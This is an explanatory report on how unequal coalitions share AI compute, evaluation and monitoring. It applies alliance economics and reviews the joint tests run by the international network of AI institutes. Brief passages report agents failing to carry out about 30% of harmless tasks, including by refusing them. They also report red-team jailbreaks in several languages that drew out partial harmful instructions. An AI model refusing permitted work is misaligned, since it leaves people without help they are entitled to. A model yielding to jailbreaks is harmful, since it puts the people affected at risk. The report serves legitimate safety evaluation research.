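# How coalitions with unequal capabilities share compute, evaluation and monitoring for AI safety

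## The capacities at issue and who holds them

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Britain has no major AI developer, so most of the models worth testing belong to American companies, and the institute relies on voluntary agreements because it cannot compel access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not supply its Mythos 5.1. In October, though, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models,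 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also records his caveat that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Keeping advanced AI safe depends partly on capacities that few actors have, so the others must reach agreements with those that do. They often do this in a coalition, a group of states, institutes or companies that contribute to a shared purpose but keep their own interests and can leave. The main supplier is the member whose capacity the others cannot easily replicate. The others depend on it to the extent that it can withdraw that capacity and they cannot soon replace it.

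Compute means the chips and data centres that train, run and test AI models. Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Monitoring means observing compute, training or deployment to learn whether others keep to agreed rules. These three capacities are hard to copy for different reasons, so a coalition's options for dealing with that difficulty also differ.

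### Compute

A large computing cluster requires chips, electricity and the capital to pay for both well before any return. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected from existing machines that the leading system of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, though such trends can break. For comparison, OpenAI's entire computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The 1.9-gigawatt figure comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, models and data centres.

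Few states can spend at this level. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects the capital spending of five American companies to pass $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union's July 2026 tender for up to seven "AI gigafactories" offers up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Delay adds to the problem. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If that holds, by the time a government has spent two years planning and building a cluster, the market will be selling about six times as much computing power per quarter as when planning began.

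Acquiring compute takes a willing seller as well as money. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that using these processors will leave the cluster exposed to American jurisdiction. China makes its own chips, but Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

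The usual unit for comparing stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. This comparison uses rated speed, and performance on a real job may differ. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave 75% and 15% in 2025, but those are shares of the performance of the machines in its own dataset, so the two sets of figures do not show a decline in either country. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts the two countries together at around 90% of supercomputing capacity. The United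 States is clearly ahead of China, but none of these figures is reliable to the second digit. The Chinese share is especially uncertain because customs records are a poor guide to smuggled chips.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that run the largest fleets of data centres, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The count attributes chips to their owners regardless of location, and it does not cover every owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, so a main supplier of models can still depend on other companies for chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

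A handful of companies, not the US government, own most of the American 72%. The government's control over it comes from law, mainly export controls. A foreign partner that wants to use American compute therefore needs the continuing agreement of both the owner and the US government.

### Evaluation

An evaluator needs skilled staff, a set of tests and a model to run them on. Part of the skill is in attacking models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article, describes how UK AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to coax hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Much of the rest is in checking results patiently. A model's score depends on the software around it, so evaluators try many set-ups to find its highest ability. They then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to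 see whether it really solved a problem or failed only because the question had a flaw.

All this costs far less than a cluster. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated what it would cost to equip the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of UK AISI. A minimal centre that runs basic tests would need $26 million a year. A centre able to carry out all the tasks the government's AI Action Plan assigns it would need $84 million a year, less than 0.05% of the cost of the projected $200 billion machine. The estimate sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads.

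Skilled staff are harder to get than money. UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some expertise is in other parts of government. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to build its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with agencies that already know those weapons, but a small state may have no such agency. The Institute for Progress also expects a finished test to last many years before it needs major changes, which seems optimistic when each generation of models can do tasks that the previous one couldn't.

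Evaluators also need access to the model, which they cannot secure by spending more on equipment or staff. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, the valuable form is pre-release access, meaning permission to test the model before its developer releases it. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing.

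Published budgets for the main institutes count different things. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities on its undated website. In May 2026, The Star reported £360 million of government money, presumably a total over several years, and roughly 100 employees in all. The government announced a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

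CAISI has far less money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the Institute for Progress puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which Congress had not settled as of the June presentation. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore also have institutes, but NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the British one the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The United States and Britain each have something to offer the other, since the United States has most of the models but a small public evaluator, and Britain has the largest evaluator but hardly any models.

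### Monitoring

Chip records are the most accessible part of monitoring. Sales reports, company accounts and customs data show roughly how much compute exists, where it went and where somebody may be hiding it. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

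A method like this can detect that something is wrong but not measure by how much. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. An error that large would severely undermine efforts to verify a cap on national compute. The records also have gaps because a chip maker books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers and sells them on.

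Inspections could close some of these gaps, since inspectors can count the machines in a data centre. But inspectors need the host's consent, and counting the machines does not show what they are computing. Intelligence from satellites, intercepted messages or human sources does not require consent, but most states lack the agencies to gather it, and those that have them share findings sparingly because doing so can expose sources. The Institute for Progress estimates that even CAISI would need a larger budget to work closely with American intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects.

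Testing a finished model is a poor substitute for watching its training. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Perhaps its collaborations with companies cover safeguards but not training. An institute that can't see training could report that a model is dangerous without knowing that a company had begun to train a more dangerous one.

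Monitoring has no unit like the H100-equivalent for compute, so its concentration can't be expressed as a percentage. Chip makers hold the sales records, host governments decide who may enter a data centre, and a few states hold most of the relevant intelligence.

### Sharing machine time, results or know-how

A main supplier can share the capacity itself, what the capacity produces, or the knowledge of how to build it. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive the capacity itself. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a 'world first'* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have committed £200 million of credits for using their models. Machine time on a shared supercomputer works the same way. The recipient immediately gains abilities it would otherwise lack, but loses them when the supplier ends access. Reciprocity reduces this risk. ECFR proposes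 that the EU open its gigafactories to other middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight, other than the United States and China) in return for money and access to their machines, so that a member who shut others out would lose something too.

Test results leave the recipient with more, because a government that has read them keeps what it learned. UK AISI, for example, published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the government still depends on the institute for the next set of results, and it has to trust tests that it did not run. The results can also stop coming for reasons unrelated to the recipients. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter of 26 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The published findings may also be a small part of the total, since UK AISI shares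 much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

Know-how is the hardest capacity to take back. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to publish best practice in testing for other institutes. If Britain stopped sharing, a foreign team that had learned to use Inspect could carry on using it, and the team's knowledge would go out of date only slowly.

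Know-how reduces a country's dependence on others more for some capacities than for others. In evaluation, a country with a trained team and good software can do without another country's institute, but it still needs the developer to provide a model to test. Know-how helps much less with compute, because a state that knows how to run a large cluster still has to obtain the chips. Monitoring falls in between, because anyone can learn to compare customs ledgers, but inspecting a locked data centre requires access that expertise doesn't provide.

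For any coalition of this kind, four questions bring out the terms on which its members deal with one another:

1. Who supplies what? One member may supply chips and another testing skill, and a company and its government may each control part of the same capacity.
2. By what contribution rule, meaning the formula or custom that fixes what each member pays or supplies? A loose rule leaves room for free-riding, where a member enjoys the shared benefit and leaves others to pay for it.
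3. Who receives what? Members may get machine time, results or know-how, and those who pay most may or may not get more.
4. What happens if the main supplier withdraws? That depends on each member's outside option, which is whatever it could still obtain if it left or the supplier cut it off, and on how long it would take to obtain it.

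## How unequal members divide the cost of a shared good

When UK AISI finds a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, the fix also protects users in countries that paid nothing for the test. Economists call such a benefit a public good. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) defines a public good as one that non-payers can't practically be kept from enjoying, or that an extra member can enjoy at little or no cost to the others. The repaired model meets both conditions. An unpublished test report meets only the second, because its owner can withhold it but can also share it at almost no cost. An hour of supercomputer time meets neither, because its owner can refuse access and an hour used by one member is unavailable to the others.

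A supplier that can't stop others from using the good tends to pay more than its share of the cost. If it can exclude them, it can charge them for access, and they come to depend on it.

### The 1966 theory of alliances

Olson and Zeckhauser showed that self-interest could explain why the larger members of NATO spent a bigger fraction of their income on defence than the smaller ones did. Their reasoning was that each member pays the full cost of whatever it supplies but gets only part of the benefit. Some Americans instead attributed the difference to their country's greater sense of responsibility.

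Suppose three members share G units of capacity, and each unit costs 1. The largest member values the capacity at 8 ln G and the other two value it at ln G each, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A little more capacity is worth 8/G per unit to the largest member, which therefore keeps buying until 8/G falls to 1, at G = 8. At that point, a little more is worth only 1/8 per unit to each of the other two, so they buy nothing.

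The efficient total is G = 10, where the three members' combined benefit from more capacity, 10/G per unit, equals the cost of 1. The coalition stops two units short. A ninth unit would bring the largest member 0.94 and each small member 0.12, or 1.18 in all, but nobody buys it because no single member's benefit covers the cost. The largest member pays the whole cost and receives 80% of the value.

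Inequality does increase the amount supplied. If ten equal members each valued the capacity at 1 ln G, the efficient total would still be 10, but they would supply only 1 in total if each decided separately what to contribute. A coalition with one very interested member gets most of what it needs, though that member will probably come to resent the terms.

The small members contribute exactly zero only because the example leaves out income effects. A country that receives free protection is in effect richer, and it may spend some of the gain on more protection. With these effects included, Olson and Zeckhauser expect small members to pay something, but less than in proportion to their size. They allow an exception for major wars, when a country may not cut its own effort at all if an ally does more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States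 mobilised.

Members also contribute more when their spending serves their own interests. Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, and those troops may also have strengthened NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance can gain from a certain amount of suspicion among its members, because each then keeps larger forces for its own reasons. A coalition could similarly gain compute if a government builds a cluster to help its own industry and later lends part of it to the coalition.

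As a remedy, they recommend sharing the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as its benefit. In the example, the largest member would pay 80% of every unit and the small members 10% each. The largest would then want more until 8/G fell to 0.8, and each small member would want more until 1/G fell to 0.1. Both conditions give G = 10, so all three members want the efficient amount.

The members might still disagree about which units the new shares should cover. If the shares covered all ten, each small member would pay 1 for an increase in capacity worth only 0.22 to it, since it used to get the first eight units free, so it would do better to refuse. If the largest member kept paying for the first eight units and the group shared only the cost of the last two, each small member would pay 0.2 for the same 0.22 and the largest would pay 1.6 for 1.79, so every member would gain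 slightly. A coalition that wants its free-riders to agree to a contribution rule may therefore have to leave existing costs with whoever already pays them and share only the cost of growth.

### The evidence from NATO

In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest of the 14 members in Olson and Zeckhauser's data, spent 1.7%. The rank correlation between members' gross national product and the percentage they spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The fit is loose; Portugal, for example, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, more than any member except the United States.

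They found a similar pattern at the United Nations, which assigns each member a quota. Among 97 members, those with larger economies tended to come closer to paying their full quota or to exceed it by more, with a correlation of 0.40. The evidence for foreign aid was weaker, because one of two data sets showed a clear correlation but the correlation in the other fell just short of statistical significance.

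The most persuasive part of the paper concerns NATO's pipelines, supply depots and other common infrastructure. The members had negotiated a fixed percentage for each country, so every member paid part of the cost of any addition. This arrangement should stop small members from free-riding, and the correlation between national income and the share of income spent on infrastructure was negative, at −0.54. The paper's figures for 1960 imply that the United States had 63% of the members' combined income and 74% of their combined military budgets but paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill.

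However, the contribution rule may not fully explain the small members' contributions. The facilities were in continental Europe, where building them earned the host countries foreign currency, and the host countries eventually owned them. Small members therefore had private reasons to pay. Fixed shares are still common in international bodies. For example, assessed contributions fund the nuclear test-ban monitoring network.

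Later studies have challenged the link between size and free-riding. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, object that the United States had military interests worldwide and would have spent more than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. A correlation between size and spending can't separate the effect of those interests from free-riding by Denmark. Olson and Zeckhauser calculated a correlation of 0.64 for 1960, but Plümper and Neumayer cite later work by Todd Sandler and John Forbes that put it at 0.32 for the same year and only 0.10 by 1975. Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline to changes in strategy and weapons. As NATO relied less on nuclear deterrence, which covers every ally at once, each country had more reason to pay for forces that protected its own territory.

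Plümper and Neumayer instead examined how fast 12 allies increased their military spending between 1956 and 1988 in response to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in the years when it outpaced American growth. They added the two responses and counted a country as a free-rider if the sum was below 1. West Germany's sum was about 0.63 and Britain's was below zero. Every ally except Portugal counted as a free-rider, although West Germany's classification was uncertain in one of the robustness checks.

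However, small allies did not free-ride more than middle-sized ones. The correlation between size and the degree of free-riding was 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Location seemed to matter more. With Portugal left out, allies close to a Warsaw Pact country free-rode less. The authors acknowledge that their method measures growth, so an ally that started out paying far too little and then kept pace would not count as a free-rider.

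NATO may also be a poor guide to other alliances. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021) examines 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and finds little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's combined economy free-ride. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries with defence ties spend less mainly because cooperation lets them produce security more efficiently, so low spending isn't proof of free-riding.

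*The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) examines the case closest to that of a main supplier. Elias collected 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan to contribute to the common effort. The allies free-rode 45% of the time, and their likelihood of doing so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. In AI coalitions, whether a member can be excluded is probably a better guide to free-riding than its size. A small state has a strong reason to leave the cost of safer models to others, because it will benefit anyway, but it has much less reason to refuse a contribution to a cluster whose owner can close its account.

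### When the best or the weakest effort counts

So far every unit has counted equally, whoever supplied it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Sometimes only the best effort counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and only one needs to succeed. In other cases the result depends on the weakest effort. If each family on a low island maintains its own stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

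If only the best effort counts, the largest of the same three members again supplies 8 and the others nothing. But any capacity the small members built for themselves would now be wasted, because it would be worse than what already existed. They could contribute usefully only by giving money to the largest member.

If the weakest link sets the level for the whole group, each member has to pay for its own link. The small members want a level of only 1, so the largest gains nothing by raising its own link further. The efficient level is 3.3, where the combined marginal benefit, 10/G, equals the marginal cost of raising all three links. The shortfall arises because the members want different amounts, and it would vanish if all three valued the good equally. It is not caused by free-riding, since a member that cut its effort would lower the level for itself too. The largest member can reduce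 the shortfall by paying to strengthen the others' links. If it paid for all the improvement above 1, it would raise every link to about 2.7 and still be better off.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three cases in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They expected the least free-riding when the weakest effort determined how much of the good was provided, and the most when the best effort did. The results strongly confirmed this.

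Hirshleifer developed these cases long before sharing AI capacity was a concern, so applying them to compute, evaluation and security is an interpretation, not an established result.

Members' contributions of compute mostly just add up when the work divides into separate jobs. Ten research teams, for example, can run ten experiments on ten small clusters. Training one very large model, however, is possible only above a certain amount of compute, and because the machines have to work closely together, several scattered clusters may not replace one big one.

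When several institutes evaluate a model, the result often depends on the best single effort. If one institute discovers that the model can help a user make a weapon and shares the finding, ten weaker institutes that missed it add little. This favours paying the most capable institute to do the testing. But evaluators make mistakes, and a second team can catch some of them. Tests in different languages also complement each other, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another.

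When several partners hold the same secret, its security depends on the partner that protects it least. A thief who wants a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, can steal them from the site with the poorest protection. A partner with excellent security gains little by improving it further, and might do better to pay for guards and engineers at the weakest site. It could also refuse to send the weights there, which is cheaper but makes the other members more dependent on the well-protected partner.

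### Bargaining over a capacity that one member holds

A theory of voluntary contributions isn't enough to determine what happens when the main supplier can exclude the others and demand payment. The Shapley value, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is one way to divide the gains in that case. Each member's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

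Suppose that one evaluator can serve two payers, A and B, and that each payer it serves creates a value of 6 after costs. Nothing happens without the evaluator, and the evaluator creates nothing without a payer. The three can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Evaluator adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluator, A, B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Evaluator, B, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A, evaluator, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
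| B, evaluator, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A, B, evaluator | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, evaluator | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The evaluator gets half of the total of 12 because neither payer can do anything without it. Each payer would keep 3 of the 6 it gains and pay the other 3 to the evaluator.

If a second, equally good evaluator can also serve both payers, the total is still 12, but the shares change. The two payers' benefits add up, so we can calculate the shares for one payer at a time. A and the two evaluators can join in six orders. A adds 6 in the four orders where at least one evaluator joins before it, for an average of 4. Each evaluator adds 6 only in the one order where it joins after A and before the other evaluator, for an average of 1. The 6 that B creates divides in the same way, so each evaluator gets 1 + 1 = 2 and each payer gets 4.

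The second evaluator has produced nothing that the first couldn't, yet its presence has cut the first evaluator's share from 6 to 2 and raised the payers' combined share from 6 to 8. The payers would therefore be willing to spend up to 2 between them to create the second evaluator. A member worried about the coalition's dependence on the first evaluator would have a good reason to fund the second, even if a coalition that looked only at the quality of testing might call it a waste of money.

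The Shapley value makes the strong assumptions that all members know what every possible group could achieve, can pay one another freely, and end up working together. It gives equal weight to every order in which members could join, and doesn't account for who is more patient or can make a more credible threat. It also assumes that a group's value doesn't depend on what outsiders do. This assumption suits a service such as private test results, but it fails for a public good, where a party that stays out still benefits.

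The shares are best read as a measure of how much each member matters, since actual bargaining could turn out differently. For instance, two evaluators competing on price might undercut each other until they only covered their costs, leaving each payer with the full 6. They might also agree not to compete and charge as much as a single evaluator would.

Olson and Zeckhauser argue that small members usually have the advantage in alliance bargaining. A treaty commits the large member to defend them before anyone has settled who pays. If the large member threatened to withdraw its forces, it would hurt itself most, since it values the common defence most. It would also gain little from bargaining hard, because even a generous contribution from a small ally would hardly change the total.

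The two accounts are compatible because they describe goods that differ in whether the supplier can exclude others. The United States couldn't easily leave Belgium undefended while it defended West Germany and France. A developer, by contrast, can close one country's account and keep serving its neighbor. Many AI coalitions provide both kinds of good, so the same large member may bear too much of the cost of preventing a disaster and still have more bargaining power over access.

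### Hold-up and the control of hubs

The Shapley value treats members as if they all bargained before anyone committed. In practice, a partner often has to commit first, which can lead to hold-up, where a supplier imposes worse terms once others rely on it.

Suppose payer A must spend 2 on secure rooms and staff training before it can use the evaluator's service, which is worth 6 to it. The evaluator promises to charge 3, so A expects to gain 1. Once A has spent the 2, the evaluator raises its price to 5. A now loses 1 if it accepts (6 − 5 − 2) and 2 if it refuses, so it accepts terms it would have rejected at the start.

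A payer that expects this won't spend the 2, and the evaluator loses a customer. The evaluator therefore has a reason to commit itself, for example by signing a long contract or by coming to depend on its partners for something in return. The payer can protect itself by keeping a small testing team of its own, even if the team costs more than the service it replaces. Dismissing such a team to save money makes the payer more dependent in a way that is easy to overlook, because it can stop paying salaries in a month but the skill may take years to rebuild.

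In a hold-up, the supplier usually wants more money or more influence over the partnership. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe a form of power in which the supplier may not want anything. Many international networks send most of their traffic through a few hubs. Companies usually build these hubs for commercial reasons, and users join the biggest because everyone else is already there. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it against others.

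Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a network hub. The panopticon effect is the ability to collect information from the traffic that passes through the hub, and the chokepoint effect is the ability to cut somebody off from it. Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

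To gain power from controlling a hub, a state needs both laws that let it give orders to the company and officials who know how to use those laws, so two states with similar hubs may have very different amounts of power. Each use of that power gives other countries a reason to find a way around the hub, although this can take many years.

Chip designers, cloud providers and frontier model developers are hubs of this sort in AI. A government that never took part in a coalition's bargain can override it, even if a contract rules out hold-up. The export order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 was such an intervention. A second supplier offers little protection if the same government has authority over both. In the Shapley example, each evaluator's share fell to 2 because the payers could turn to the other evaluator, an option they lose if one official can close both.

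### Two experiments with unequal groups

Real coalitions differ in so many respects that it is hard to isolate the effect of inequality. Experimenters can assign it at random.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Each group had to collect €120 in a common fund over ten rounds, with each player giving €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group fell short, there was a 50% chance that all its members would lose their remaining money. To create inequality, the experimenters made three players pay €4 in each of the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. This left the poor players with €28 each and the rich players with €40. In some groups, players could also announce how much they intended to give, but the announcements weren't binding.

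Without announcements, five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal groups reached it. In the successful groups, the rich players tended to make up the difference and to signal early that they would.

The incentives help explain why this was difficult. Rich players had less to gain than poor players from paying an equal share of the €120. That share was €20 per person, and the poor players had already paid €12 of theirs. A rich player who paid the full €20 would go home with €20. A rich player who gave nothing and let the group fail had a 50% chance of keeping €40, which is worth the same on average. A poor player who paid the remaining €8 would also end up with €20, compared with an average of €14 if they paid nothing more and the group failed.

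With only ten groups per condition, a gap between five successes and two could easily be chance. The larger effect among unequal groups, from two successes to six once the players could make announcements, is more suggestive but also uncertain. The behaviour of the successful groups is perhaps the more useful finding, since it suggests that a rich member can help by committing early and visibly.

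*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) added a second kind of inequality. Players differed in endowment, the amount they could contribute, and in productivity, the factor by which the game multiplied each contribution. They played repeatedly and shared the resulting pot equally. Total payoffs were highest when the more productive player also had the larger endowment. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, cooperation quickly broke down.

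A two-player example from Hauser and colleagues shows the reason. One player has 25 units and a productivity of 1.9, and the other has 75 units and a productivity of 1.3. If both contribute everything, the pot is 25 × 1.9 + 75 × 1.3 = 145, and each player receives 72.5. The richer player would have had 75 by contributing nothing, so full cooperation leaves that player worse off. If the endowments are swapped, the pot rises to 75 × 1.9 + 25 × 1.3 = 175, and each player receives 87.5, which is more than either would have by keeping their money.

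For an AI coalition, this is an argument for giving money and machines to the members that can use them best, even if this makes the coalition more unequal. But it works in the game because the players divide the pot equally. If the productive member could keep the results to itself, the others would have no reason to hand over their resources.

Inequality hurt the groups in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment but could help those in Hauser and colleagues' experiment. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) offer an explanation in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*. Using theory and experiments, they found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when every contribution adds proportionally to the result, but lowers it when the group has to reach a threshold. Pooling computing time for many small experiments resembles the first case, while raising enough money for one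 large cluster resembles the second. To fund the cluster, a coalition of unequal members probably needs an early pledge from its richest member.

Hilbe, who co-wrote both the 2019 and the 2026 papers, told Nautilus that "by solving the simple model, we don't solve the climate change problem". Unlike students playing for €40, a government has to persuade a parliament to pay and may not know what its partners can afford. It also expects to deal with them for decades. An effect found in the experiments might have the same direction among states, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same size.

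*Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reviews earlier laboratory experiments and notes that rich players often contribute a smaller fraction of their money than poor ones do. Olson and Zeckhauser found the opposite in NATO, where the richest ally contributed a larger fraction. The difference may come from the design of the games, which often give every player the same benefit from the public good, whereas a large country usually has more to protect than a small one. If so, the pattern to expect in AI safety depends on how much each member stands to lose in a disaster.

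In both experiments, the rich players could refuse to contribute, but they could not take away what the poor players needed to play. The results are therefore better evidence of how members might pay for a shared cluster or institute than of how they would bargain with someone who can switch it off.

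## Joint model testing by the international network of AI institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to develop common ways of testing advanced models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No member has been able to do much to cut off the others' access, because the network has mostly tested models that anyone can download, using software that anyone can copy. Its work therefore gives some idea of how members with unequal capabilities divide a task when they can hardly exclude one another.

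After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of renewed focus on measurement and announces Britain as coordinator. The members completed their first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as at the start, so the Chinese and Indian institutes remain outside. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, also count ten members and, having consulted the network's reports as late as October 2026, found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

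### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models, three open and one closed |
| Tests | School maths, reading, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
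| Ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Other members' part | Discussion of results | Translation, annotation, a French hacking test | Translation, annotation, new fraud tasks from Kenya |

All three exercises used Inspect, from Britain, and Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore. The Australian government's notice, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), also names Japan as a lead of the third exercise.

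The 2024 pilot tested the institutes' evaluation methods. Each lead institute ran the same model on the same school maths problems, and the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the three teams compared code and transcripts and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and gave it different amounts of room to reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, where the teams had deliberately chosen different prompts, the American score was 82.7 and the British score was 73.3. The American team had spent more time refining its instructions. A nine-point gap can be larger than the difference between two competing models, so a government that receives a score from another country's institute also needs to know how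 the institute obtained it.

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members produced more than 6,000 translations. Singapore then ran the prompts through both models in all ten languages, a third model graded the answers, and members checked the grades in the languages they knew.

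Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automatic grader can easily miss such answers. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the network's summary for the Paris summit, reports that human reviewers disagreed with the grader especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

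The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan a course of action and use tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that one agent passed 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks on average and the other 23%. The chat models in the second exercise had passed about 99% in their best categories. The agents' pass rates were low partly because of incompetence, since an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or misusing its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

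The automatic graders also did worse with agents. They disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient.

In the hacking strand, Britain, the EU and Australia varied the settings to see which ones mattered. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference. Ten attempts per task gave hardly more certainty than five, and doubling the amount of text a model could produce barely raised its success rate. These results suggest that an institute with little money could halve its computing bill when testing similar models, but the saving probably doesn't carry over to stronger ones. The models in the exercise solved few of the harder tasks at any budget, and the network's later guidance cites work by UK AISI in which larger budgets revealed higher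 success rates.

### What testing open models avoids and leaves out

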